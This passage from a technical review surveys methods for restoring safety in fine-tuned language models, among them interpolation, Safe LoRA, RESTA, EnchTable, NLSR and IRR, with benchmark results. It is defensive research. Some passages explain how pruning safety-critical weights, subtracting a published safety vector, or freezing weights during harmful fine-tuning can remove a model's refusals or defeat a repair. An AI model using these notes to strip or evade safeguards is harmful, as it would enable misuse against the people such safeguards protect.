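| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Full merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 69.3 / 17.4 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

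SafeMERGE kept essentially all of the new skill, and three of the four models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning. They could exceed their original safety because the safe adapter adds new safety training. The method is therefore partly a low-compute form of retraining, and the quality of its safety data matters as much as the quality of the checkpoint.

The test used to find damaged layers also matters a lot. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by the size of the difference instead of its direction, Llama-3.1's accuracy fell to 42.1%, far below the original model's, and 17.4% of its answers were still harmful. This suggests that large updates are not necessarily harmful.

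The safety gains warrant some caution. Djuhera and colleagues chose the settings for all the methods on the same prompts they used for the final scores, as is common in this field. They checked this for one model by choosing the threshold on a fifth of the data and testing on the rest, and the results held up. A bigger limitation is that they did not measure over-refusal, which an adapter trained on harmful requests with safe answers could well increase.

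### Safe Delta: choosing among individual changes

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE treat each layer's update as a unit, although a single layer can hold both useful and harmful changes. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Delta*, select among the individual weight changes instead. Their method estimates how much safety the changes cost, then keeps the set of changes that gives the most utility without exceeding a limit on the total loss of safety. If change j adds u_j to utility and costs s_j in safety, the problem is roughly to choose a set S that

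maximizes Σ u_j over the changes in S, subject to Σ s_j ≤ ε

where ε is the limit. Suppose there are three changes, with utilities of 5, 4 and 1 and safety costs of 1, 3 and 2, and that the limit is 3. The best choice is to keep the changes worth 5 and 1, which together cost exactly 3, and to return the remaining weight to its aligned value. Safe Delta then adds a compensation vector, a further small adjustment to the weights that offsets some of the safety loss still left.

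This design adapts the strength of the repair to the damage. If harmless fine-tuning reduces safety only slightly, nearly all of its changes fit within the limit, whereas interpolation at a fixed α would shrink them anyway. Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta preserved safety across four datasets without losing the gains from harmless data. The repair is only as good as its estimates of safety loss, though, and adding up the losses from individual changes ignores how those changes interact.

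Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed a related method, IRR (Identify, Remove, and Recalibrate). It deletes the changes it identifies as unsafe and adjusts the ones it keeps. They tested it on models fine-tuned with LoRA and on models in which all the weights had changed.

Even with the adaptive methods, someone has to choose how strong the repair should be. *TRACE* (2026) considers a company that fine-tunes models for many customers. One customer uploads harmful examples, and another uploads ordinary dialogues to summarize. A setting strong enough to repair the first customer's model may damage the second's, and TRACE argues that Safe LoRA and Safe Delta still depend on such a setting.

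### What each method needs

All these repairs require access to the damaged model's weights. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, usually only the company can apply the repairs.

The models must also share an architecture and a common origin. Averaging 0.70 and 0.40 makes sense only if the two weights serve the same function in their respective models. Llama and Qwen models have matrices of different shapes. Even networks of identical shape generally arrange what they learn differently if they were trained from separate random starting points.

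| Method | Reference | Data and training | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation | Aligned checkpoint | None | α |
| Safe LoRA | Aligned checkpoint and an unaligned counterpart | None | τ, or the number of layers |
| SafeMERGE | The same pair, plus a safe adapter | 500 to 1,000 safety examples and one short training run | τ and α |
| Safe Delta | The weights from before fine-tuning | A way to estimate safety loss | Limit on safety loss |

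Interpolation is the least demanding method. With LoRA, it doesn't require a separate download of the original weights, because the adapter leaves them unchanged. The repairer multiplies the adapter's update by 1 − α, where α is the weight given to the original model. This works only if the adapter comes as a separate file. If the uploader has already merged it into the weights, the repairer has to find the original checkpoint, because averaging with a different version of the model would also mix in every other difference between the two versions.

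Safe LoRA needs both an aligned and an unaligned model, and the unaligned one is much easier to replace if it is missing. Many developers publish the base model, which can serve as the unaligned one, alongside the chat model. Where they don't, the repairer can make an unaligned model by fine-tuning the aligned one on a few harmful examples. Hsu and colleagues got almost the same results that way.

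Most of the effort in these repairs goes into choosing the settings, since each candidate model must be tested for both safety and utility before anyone can tell which repair was strong enough. Computing the repair is rarely the obstacle. *SafeGene* (2026) rates Safe LoRA as needing less computation than SafeMERGE because it involves no training, but SafeMERGE's safe adapter has to be trained only once for each original model, and the merge runs on an ordinary processor.

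## Can the harmful part of the change be subtracted?

Interpolation weakens useful changes as much as harmful ones, and the selective methods require searching each damaged model for the changes to undo. Another approach is to measure once the weight change that makes a model harmful, then subtract it from every model that needs repair.

The idea comes from task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022). A task vector is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. Adding it to the original model gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it moves the original model in the opposite direction. To make GPT-2 less toxic, the researchers fine-tuned a copy on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original GPT-2. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to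 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

The same arithmetic can repair a damaged model. Call the weights of an unsafe model minus those of its aligned counterpart the harm vector, H. The safety vector S is the aligned weights minus the unsafe ones, so S = −H, and subtracting one is the same as adding the other:

damaged − γH = damaged + γS

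The number γ sets the strength of the repair. Suppose fine-tuning changed one weight by +0.30, which taught the model medicine, and another by −0.20, which weakened its refusals. Interpolation with α = 0.5 leaves changes of +0.15 and −0.10, which removes half of the medical knowledge along with half of the damage. If the safety vector is 0 for the first weight and +0.20 for the second, adding it with γ = 1 leaves changes of +0.30 and 0, which undoes only the damage. Real weights don't divide this neatly between skills and safety, and most of the later work tries to address this problem.

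### RESTA

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) used task arithmetic to restore lost safety, a method they called RESTA. Their argument starts from an ideal fine-tuning run, which would teach the task through a change T to the model's weights without affecting safety.

1. The ideal model is θ + T, where θ is the aligned checkpoint.
2. Real fine-tuning also pushes the model some distance λ against the safety vector, so the damaged model is θ + T − λS.
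3. The repair adds γS, which gives θ + T − (λ − γ)S.

If γ equals λ, the last term vanishes and the repair recovers the ideal model. Otherwise an error of (λ − γ)S remains. With γ = 0.5, a badly damaged model with λ = 0.8 ends up at θ + T − 0.3S, which leaves three-eighths of the damage. With the same γ, a lightly damaged model with λ = 0.3 ends up at θ + T + 0.2S. Here the repair overshoots the ideal model, and the repaired model may refuse too much or lose some of its skill.

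Nobody can observe λ directly, and the equation is true for any value of λ because T can be whatever is left over. It becomes a claim about the model only if some λ exists for which θ + T is both skilled and safe. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every model and didn't estimate λ.

Computing the safety vector requires an unsafe version of the aligned model. The pretrained base model is a poor choice because it differs from the chat model in helpfulness as well as safety, a problem Safe LoRA shares. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore made an unsafe copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with answers that complied. They expected this to remove the model's safety but leave its helpfulness mostly intact, so that the two models would differ mainly in safety.

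They tested the vector on models fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, on code and on mathematics. The 100 questions came from CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions that they had written with the help of an unaligned model. Their main results are a fairer test because they come from three other benchmarks. The vector cut the average rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models. The original Llama-2's rate was about 1.5%. On CATQA, the rate for the LoRA models fell from 33.6% to 12.2%, still well above the original model's 2.2%.

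The vector helped less in other languages, although the original model was also less safe in those languages. On a Chinese translation of CATQA, the share of harmful answers from the LoRA models fell only from 55.1% to 37.8%.

The repair reduced task skill only slightly. Averaged over the five tasks, the repaired LoRA models kept about four-fifths of their gains from fine-tuning, and the repaired fully fine-tuned models kept nearly all of theirs. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, the most likely effect of over-correction.

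The 5.1% figure also depends on a second step called DARE, short for "drop and rescale". Before the safety vector is added, DARE sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and divides the rest by 0.7. For example, ten changes of 0.07 each become seven changes of 0.10, with the same total. The idea is that fine-tuning changes are highly redundant, so the model keeps the skill it learned, while fewer changes remain to counteract the safety vector. DARE did little by itself. Combined with the safety vector, it lowered the average for LoRA from 6.2% to 5.1% but didn't improve the result after full fine-tuning.

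### Matching the repair to the damage

RESTA adds the same vector to every model, regardless of how fine-tuning changed it. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* that RESTA's success therefore depends on how well the vector matches the actual damage. They instead look for the damage in the fine-tuned model's own task vector.

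The method gives each changed weight a trainable score, which sets the chance that the weight keeps its new value rather than returning to its aligned one. It trains these scores on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question, so that the combined model becomes more likely to give the safe ones. Each weight can only take one of its two existing values, so this is a restricted form of retraining. It is closely related to Safe Delta, which also chooses among individual changes.

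The benefit was clearest in mathematics. Full fine-tuning had raised the GSM8K accuracy of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, from 1.3% to 15.1%. RESTA cut it to 2.9%, whereas subspace-oriented fusion left it at 15.2%. Subspace-oriented fusion also restored more safety than RESTA in a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA. Yi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare each model's answers with those of the unaligned base model, and a model's score was how often GPT-3.5 judged its answer less harmful. On CATQA questions, the aligned model scored 76, the damaged models 37 on average, RESTA 52 and subspace-oriented fusion 77. On a second benchmark, BeaverTails, subspace-oriented fusion raised the score only from 8 to 34, compared with 53 for the aligned model.

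### EnchTable: a cleaner vector

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, kept the safety vector but changed how to make it and how much of it to add. Ordinary fine-tuning is nonlinear. Doubling a change in the weights need not double its effect, and two changes together can do something that neither does alone. For very small changes d, however, a linear approximation works well:

output at θ + d ≈ output at θ + d × (slope of the output at θ)

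Under this approximation, the effects of separate changes add up. If one change raises the model's refusal score by 2 and another lowers it by 0.5, the two together raise it by 1.5. EnchTable treats the approximation as exact when it trains its unsafe copy on 1,000 harmful examples, and aims to get a safety vector that interferes less with other skills.

It then scales the safety vector to a fixed fraction of the length of the model's task vector, one tenth by default. It shrinks the safety vector further in layers where the main directions of the two vectors overlap, because a safety correction there is more likely to interfere with the task.

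Wu and colleagues tested EnchTable and RESTA on three public models built on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, followed by the score on the model's task. The EnchTable figures are for the version that edits only the feed-forward layers, which was the safest of the three versions.

| Model | Before repair | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2 / 67.4 | 2.0 / 61.6 | 1.9 / 64.4 |
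| Mathematics | 47.1 / 59.7 | 4.2 / 44.3 | 0.6 / 59.6 |
| Medicine | 8.3 / 73.7 | 23.3 / 61.7 | 0.2 / 73.8 |

EnchTable kept more of the skill in all three cases. The medical result is the most surprising, because RESTA made the model less accurate and almost three times as harmful. Results on other architectures were more mixed. On a Qwen coding model, the two methods left nearly the same share of harmful answers (5.4% and 5.6%). On a Mistral model, RESTA had almost no effect, while EnchTable reduced harmful answers from 64.8% to 15.0%.

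The contribution of the linear training is less clear. When Wu and colleagues removed it but kept the scaling, the code model still gave harmful answers 63.7% of the time. Yet RESTA, which also uses an ordinary nonlinear vector, reduced the same model's rate to 2.0%. The linear training evidently matters within EnchTable, but a safety vector can work without it.

EnchTable also held up well against ten kinds of jailbreak, including one that revises its prompt over many rounds. The near-zero success rate for that attack may be too low, because the test counted an attack as failed if the answer contained any of a list of phrases, including "However", which can easily appear in a harmful answer.

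### LSSF: keeping only part of the vector

Even a vector made from harmful examples may encode more than safety. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that part of such a vector suppresses general ability, and that the useful part lies in a small number of directions. Their method tries to keep only those directions.

1. Run the aligned model on 128 harmful requests with safe refusals, and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
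2. Find the directions in which those outputs vary most.
3. Keep enough of the leading directions to cover a chosen share of the information, measured by entropy. The number differs from matrix to matrix.
4. Project the safety vector onto the directions kept, and add the result to the damaged model.

For the third step, suppose three directions account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the variation. Their entropy terms, −p log p, make up about 31%, 40% and 29% of the total entropy. With a threshold of 0.7, the method keeps the first two directions because their terms add up to about 71% of that total.

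In one test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. The fine-tuned model classified 63% of them correctly but refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. RESTA raised refusals to 33% but cut accuracy to 25%, while LSSF raised refusals to 100%, with accuracy at 64%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RESTA, because Zhou and colleagues added the whole safety vector (γ = 1), twice the strength that Bhardwaj and colleagues had used. However, the harmful examples used to compute the safety vector came from the same collection as those that Zhou and colleagues mixed into the fine-tuning data, so the vector may have matched the damage unusually well.

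Another of their experiments gives better evidence for the central idea. They trained the same Llama model on jailbreak data to make it safer, which raised its AdvBench refusals from 87% to 98%. But the training also lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0 and its instruction-following score from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the low-rank part of the change from this training to the original model, refusals still reached 98%, and both scores stayed at their original level. At least in this case, most of the harm to general ability came from parts of the change that the model didn't need to refuse jailbreaks.

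### Do safety and skill really add up?

All of these methods except subspace-oriented fusion assume that adding a safety vector changes safety and little else. Some evidence supports this. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were usually nearly orthogonal, and suggested that this is why they combine with little interference. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors roughly adds the internal features of the two models. But Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for related tasks overlapped more, and safety may well be related to many tasks, since a medical model has to discuss overdoses and a coding model security flaws.

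*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with linear approximations of themselves. The approximations were better than the original models at forgetting a task by subtraction, the result behind EnchTable's design, but less accurate after addition. Task arithmetic in ordinary networks must therefore rely partly on nonlinear effects. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting too much of a vector can damage general ability.

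Some of the repair results contradict RESTA's equation, which implies that too much of the safety vector should make a model overcautious. RESTA instead made the medical model more harmful, and EnchTable showed a similar pattern on the code model. As Wu and colleagues increased the strength of the safety vector, harmful answers became rarer until the vector was about 12% as long as the task vector, and then became more common again. The model was at least as safe as Llama-3-8B-Instruct only when the safety vector was between about 10% and 14% of the task vector's length. Past some point, a larger correction probably disrupts the model generally, including its ability to refuse.

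*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of separability. The study took the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. Harmful and mathematical updates had similar shares of their size in these directions, though the two should have differed if the directions were specific to safety. Keeping only the part of a mathematical update in these directions made the model more useful than keeping an equally large part in random directions, and the same comparison for a harmful update showed a more harmful model. Any change in these directions seems to have a strong effect.

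They then fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the update that lay in the same directions. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Removing these directions reduced skill more than removing random ones did, and reduced harm by about the same amount. This is a serious problem for methods such as Safe LoRA that filter an update through a supposed safety subspace.

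This objection is weaker for RESTA, which takes its vector from harmful fine-tuning instead of safety training. However, Ponkshe and colleagues found that, of the pairs of updates they compared, the harmful and safety updates never overlapped the most, so harmful training is not simply the reverse of safety training.

LSSF's results seem to conflict with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, but the two studies looked at different directions. Ponkshe and colleagues took theirs from differences between weights, while Zhou and colleagues took theirs from the model's activity as it refuses harmful requests. The directions Zhou and colleagues used might be more specific to safety, or they might just be the ones in which the model is most active on any text. Repeating the procedure with harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues don't report doing this. They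 also didn't measure over-refusal, so part of the rise in refusals could come from the model becoming more likely to refuse any request, including harmless ones.

The safety vector can still be useful when the separation is imperfect, as long as it improves safety more than it reduces skill, which it did in many of these tests. But the right strength varies from model to model and can't be calculated from the equation.

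### The unsafe copy as a reference

All of these methods except subspace-oriented fusion need both an aligned model and an unsafe copy of it. As with interpolation, the two models must have the same architecture and origin as the damaged model. Subspace-oriented fusion instead compares the damaged model with the aligned checkpoint and learns from safety data.

| Method | Models needed | Data needed | Training for each damaged model |
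|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Aligned checkpoint and unsafe copy | 100 harmful examples | None |
| Subspace-oriented fusion | Aligned checkpoint | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers | Scores for the changed weights |
| EnchTable | Aligned model, unsafe copy and the weights from before fine-tuning | 1,000 harmful examples | None |
| LSSF | Aligned checkpoint and unsafe copy | 500 harmful examples and 128 refusals | None |

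The unsafe copy is easy to make, and one safety vector can be reused on many damaged models. Wu and colleagues report that EnchTable takes under seven minutes in total, while retraining the code model on safety data takes about five hours.

The aligned model is harder to replace. When Wu and colleagues made their vector from the Llama-3 base model, the repaired code model gave harmful answers 72.7% of the time, compared with 2.9% when they used the instruct model. Harmful fine-tuning can't remove safety that a model never had, so the difference between the copies before and after fine-tuning contained little that could restore it. An already damaged checkpoint would probably cause the same problem.

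A safety vector is also a hazard, because subtracting it from the aligned model gives back the unsafe copy. Anyone who publishes the vector for an open model therefore publishes the unsafe version too. This adds little risk, since an unsafe copy is easy to make anyway, but a company with a closed model would have reason to keep its vector private.

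## Can safety be restored by repairing only a few neurons or weights?

A safety vector changes nearly every weight in the damaged model, including those that hold its new skill. If refusal depends on a small share of the weights, a repair could correct only those. Researchers use the term "safety-critical neurons" for the small share of neurons or weights whose removal damages safe behaviour far more than general ability. A neuron is usually a whole row or column of a weight matrix, but several of these studies use the word for a single weight.

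### Finding the weights that matter

The usual recipe comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models twice, once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. One of their scores, SNIP, estimates how much the model's error on those answers would change if the weight w were set to zero:

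score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

L is the error, which is low when the model assigns the given answer a high probability. Suppose a weight is 0.5, and the slope of L with respect to that weight is 0.04 for refusals and 0.001 for ordinary answers. Multiplying the weight by each slope gives scores of 0.02 and 0.0005, so the weight matters forty times as much for refusals. Another score, Wanda, needs no slope because it multiplies the size of the weight by the typical size of its input.

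Wei and colleagues selected the weights with the highest safety scores, excluding any that also scored high on ordinary instructions. When they deleted the top safety weights without this exclusion, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six benchmark tasks also fell from 58% to about 35%, roughly what guessing would give. With the exclusion, deleting less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly 100% and left accuracy above 50%.

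Deleting these weights shows that the model needs them to refuse, but not that fine-tuning does its damage by changing them. To test that, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. With 10 examples, freezing two-thirds of all the weights lowered the ASR from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it lowered the ASR only from 94% to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

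The later paper *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had more success with freezing weights, perhaps because it chose them better. It scored each weight by using a judge model to estimate how a small change in the weight would affect the safety of the answers, then multiplying this by how far the weight was likely to move. Adding random noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B raised its ASR from 15.3% to 59.1%, compared with 37.6% for weights chosen by SNIP and 15.6% for random ones. With the identified weights frozen, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning reduced safety by less than 1%.

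Freezing the critical weights is also a harder test than repairing them. When they are frozen, any damage to safety has to come from changes to other weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the critical weights too, so much of the damage may be there, and restoring their old values could undo it.

### NLSR: transplanting weights from a safer model

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed subspace-oriented fusion, built a repair on this idea. Their method, *NLSR* (neuron-level safety realignment), copies selected values into the damaged LoRA adapter.

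1. Build a reference that is safer than the original model. Start with an adapter trained on harmless answers, W₀, and a safer one trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, Wₐ. Then continue in the same direction: W = Wₐ + 0.9 × (Wₐ − W₀). A weight that rose from 0.20 to 0.30 between the two adapters becomes 0.39.
2. Locate the critical weights. Run safety examples through the reference, keep the directions that account for most of its output, and mark the largest 20% of the resulting weights. Unlike Wei and colleagues, NLSR doesn't exclude weights that also matter for ordinary tasks.
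3. Find the damaged layers. Compare the marked weights in each layer of the fine-tuned model with those in the reference, using cosine similarity. A random draw then decides which layers to repair, and layers with low similarity are the most likely to be chosen.
4. Copy the reference values into the marked positions in those layers.

The table shows results for models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 5% of them harmful, before and after the repair.

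| Model and task | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, sentiment of film reviews | 56.6 → 20.4 | 94.8 → 95.2 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment of film reviews | 53.1 → 18.4 | 95.2 → 95.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, sentiment of film reviews | 56.3 → 36.4 | 96.0 → 96.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, topics of news stories | 55.7 → 19.7 | 88.8 → 87.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K mathematics | 53.2 → 15.4 | 51.0 → 55.6 |

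The mathematics result is the most informative about utility, because most repairs preserve accuracy on a task as easy as judging film reviews. On GSM8K, Safe LoRA cut accuracy to 27.2% and still left 45.0% of answers harmful. NLSR also reduced harmful answers on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, from 76.1% to 23.3% after fine-tuning on data that were 10% harmful. These are large improvements, but a model that answers a fifth of harmful requests is still far from safe.

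NLSR's results depended on both which weights it patched and which values it copied into them. In the Llama film-review test, patching randomly chosen weights left 46.1% of answers harmful, compared with 30.1% for weights chosen by SNIP and 20.4% for those chosen by NLSR. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, 41.5% of answers remained harmful when Yi and colleagues copied values from the ordinary aligned model, compared with 25.1% when they used the safer reference. Much of NLSR's benefit therefore comes from adding safety that the original model never had, as with SafeMERGE's safe adapter.

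### Resetting weights a few at a time

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, return selected weights to exactly their aligned values. They choose the weights by examining how the model represents harmful requests. They feed 256 harmful prompts to both the aligned and the damaged model. For each model, they average the hidden states at the last token, two-thirds of the way through the layers. They call this average the harmful direction, and they aim to make the damaged model's direction match the aligned model's.

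The gradient shows which way each weight should move to improve the match. A weight qualifies for resetting only if that movement would bring it closer to its aligned value. Suppose a weight was 0.40 in the aligned model and is now 0.70. It qualifies only if lowering it would improve the match. Of the weights that qualify, the method resets the 0.2% with the largest gradients. It then computes new gradients and repeats the process, for up to 20 rounds.

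Two safeguards keep the repair from erasing the new skill. First, the repairer measures performance on the task after five trial rounds. If it has dropped by more than 5%, the repair starts again, this time with a rollback in every round. The rollback returns 20% of the newly reset weights to their fine-tuned values, choosing those whose reset most disturbed the model's handling of harmless prompts from the fine-tuning data. Second, if the drop exceeds 5% in any round after the trial rounds, the repair stops and the repairer keeps the model from the previous round.

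Yang and colleagues tested this on 125 fine-tuned models, made from five chat models, five tasks and five levels of contamination with harmful examples. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, while task performance fell by 2.9%. Only nine models needed the rollback. Recovery was less complete in the Llama-2 models, which had given no harmful answers before fine-tuning, and in models trained for classification. In the classification models, small weight changes hurt performance more, and the repair often had to stop early.

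The repair sometimes improved performance on one of the classification tasks, detecting toxic prompts. A Qwen model trained with 500 harmful examples scored 68.9% before the repair and 78.1% after it, close to the 79.3% of a version trained without harmful examples. The repair therefore restored some of this model's judgment about harm as well as its refusals.

The average hidden states for harmless and harmful prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.81 in the original Gemma model and 0.97 in the repaired one. Yang and colleagues use this increase to explain why some repaired models refused more harmful requests than the originals had. The increase is worrying, though, because it may also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Performance on the fine-tuning task wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because few of its prompts sound risky.

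The safeguards also require a way to measure task performance. A company that repairs a customer's model may not have one, and must then run the method without the safeguards.

### Removing the changes that oppose safety

IRR, which Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested mainly on fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, combines a safety vector with a score for each weight. A change made by fine-tuning counts as unsafe if it meets two conditions:

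- It has the opposite sign to the safety vector. If fine-tuning raised a weight by 0.30 and the safety vector lowers it by 0.05, the two conflict.
- The weight is important for refusing. The measure is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, computed on the aligned model.

The method returns these weights to their aligned values. It then slightly adjusts the remaining changes to offset the reset's effect on the task. The next table shows the results before and after the repair.

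| Fine-tuned on | Harmful answers to plain requests (%) | Harmful answers to jailbreaks (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.9 → 0.4 | 64.8 → 20.4 | 43.1 → 42.9 |
| Code | 30.0 → 1.0 | 72.6 → 18.9 | 19.0 → 19.0 |
| Chinese instructions | 10.0 → 1.2 | 43.8 → 14.7 | 36.9 → 37.1 |

The original model gave harmful answers to almost none of the plain requests and to 17.0% of the jailbreaks, so the repair brought both rates close to their original levels, with almost no loss of performance on the task.

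Wu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. When they chose the changes to revert at random, or ignored the sign condition, they lost much more task performance for the same gain in safety. Leaving out the final adjustment made only a small difference, so most of the benefit comes from reverting the right changes.

### Putting deleted weights back

Pruning is a particularly direct test of this kind of repair because the damage consists of deleted weights. Pruning shrinks a model by setting its least useful weights to zero. If usefulness is measured by performance on ordinary tasks, this may delete weights that matter mainly for safety.

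In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) pruned half the weights in the language part of six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the others. To find the heads most important to safety, the researchers suppressed one at a time and measured how much the model's internal representation of harmful requests changed. Within the most important heads, they restored deleted weights that scored high for safety and at least moderately for ordinary tasks.

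Pruning raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Qwen2-VL from 6.8% to 22.2%, and the repair lowered it to 16.8%, reversing about a third of the increase. In the two models based on Llama 3, the repair reversed only 15 to 17% of the increase. The best figure was 104%, for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, but pruning had raised that model's ASR by only 2.9 points, so a few answers change the percentage a lot. These repairs restored fewer than two of every 10,000 weights that pruning had deleted.

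Restoring whole attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL put back about 650 times as many weights as the selective repair, and left the attack success rate at 9.4% rather than 9.0%. Li, Yi and colleagues infer from this that some of the extra weights harm safety. But the difference is only two answers out of 500, so the result better supports the conclusion that the extra weights didn't help. Most of the lost safety evidently depended on weights outside the selected heads, or on many weights acting together.

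### Are the critical weights really there?

If safety has a fixed location in a model, the same method should find the same weights whichever harmful requests it uses. Li, Su and colleagues tested this with ten sets of safety examples in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026). They measured overlap as the number of weights or neurons that all ten sets selected, divided by the number that at least one set selected, so a value of 1 means the ten selections are identical.

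| Method | Overlap | Overlap after removing weights important for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

These values are low for a supposedly fixed region, but they are well above chance. NLSR selects 20% of the weights, and ten random selections of that size would share about one weight in ten million. But some of the agreement has little to do with safety. Wanda tends to select large weights whatever the examples are about, and overlap fell sharply for every method once the researchers removed weights that also matter for ordinary tasks. When each set of examples covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights for more similar topics. They may be finding weights that handle particular subjects as well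 as weights that produce refusals.

Yi and colleagues had found more agreement when they varied the scoring method instead. The weights selected by SNIP, Wanda and their own score consistently overlapped by more than 60% in the layers they compared. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the choice of scoring method, though the two studies measured overlap differently.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping directions in models' internal activity. None of the directions they examined was specific to safety.

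A repair can work even if there is no unique set of critical weights, and Li, Su and colleagues say that their findings don't negate the methods' demonstrated effectiveness. When Yang and colleagues cut the harmful prompts guiding their repair from 14 categories to two, the rate of harmful answers mostly changed by less than two points. In NLSR's tests, three ways of choosing weights all did much better than random selection. The evidence suggests that some weights matter far more to refusal than others, but that a repair can work with many different selections of them. A map of "the safety neurons" made from one dataset therefore shouldn't be taken as a full account of where a model's safety lies.

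### Other routes to a harmful answer

A small repair leaves most of the fine-tuning in place, including any new pathway that bypasses refusal. IRR's results are reassuring here, since the repaired models resisted jailbreaks about as well as the original. But those tests were static, and the repaired models might do worse on an adaptive one. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that users may wrongly assume a repaired model is completely safe.

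Someone who knew which weights a company would reset could also freeze them during harmful fine-tuning, as Wei and colleagues did. The weights would then keep their aligned values, so resetting them would change nothing. NLSR would be harder to evade this way because it copies in values that differ from the originals.

Another option is to remove the new pathway. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that deleting neurons associated with reasoning restored safe behaviour in R1, a reasoning model, which suggests that the safety mechanism was still there but inactive. The deletion also weakens the model's reasoning, so the researchers use the pruned model only to guide retraining of the full one.

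Developers can also make refusal less dependent on a few neurons. *NeuronGuard* (2026) suppresses the most critical neurons during training so that others take over part of their role. It identifies the critical neurons again at intervals because the set changes as the weights change. Repairs that rely on a list of neurons made from the aligned model could therefore target an outdated set, especially after long fine-tuning.

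### The need for the original values

Copying neurons or weights back requires knowing which ones are damaged and having their original values, or safer ones derived from a related model. The source must also match the damaged model position by position. Yang and colleagues' method and IRR take the values from the aligned checkpoint, and Hierarchical Safety Realignment takes them from the model before pruning. NLSR needs two earlier adapters to build its reference. *Q-resafe* adapts selective repair to quantized models. Antidote doesn't need old values because it deletes harmful weights without replacing them.

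The model that the repair copies from must also be safe enough. When Yi and colleagues started from a model whose only safety training was on examples of harmless answers, NLSR reduced the rate of harmful answers from 53.3% to just 46.6%. With three of the four other kinds of safety training they tried, the rate fell to about 20% or less.

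## How much safety data does retraining need?

Retraining repairs a damaged model with examples instead of saved weights. These examples, called realignment data, pair harmful requests with safe responses, and training on them determines which weights change.

The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning, the same process that usually causes the damage. For a harmful request x and a refusal made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training changes the weights to reduce

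loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

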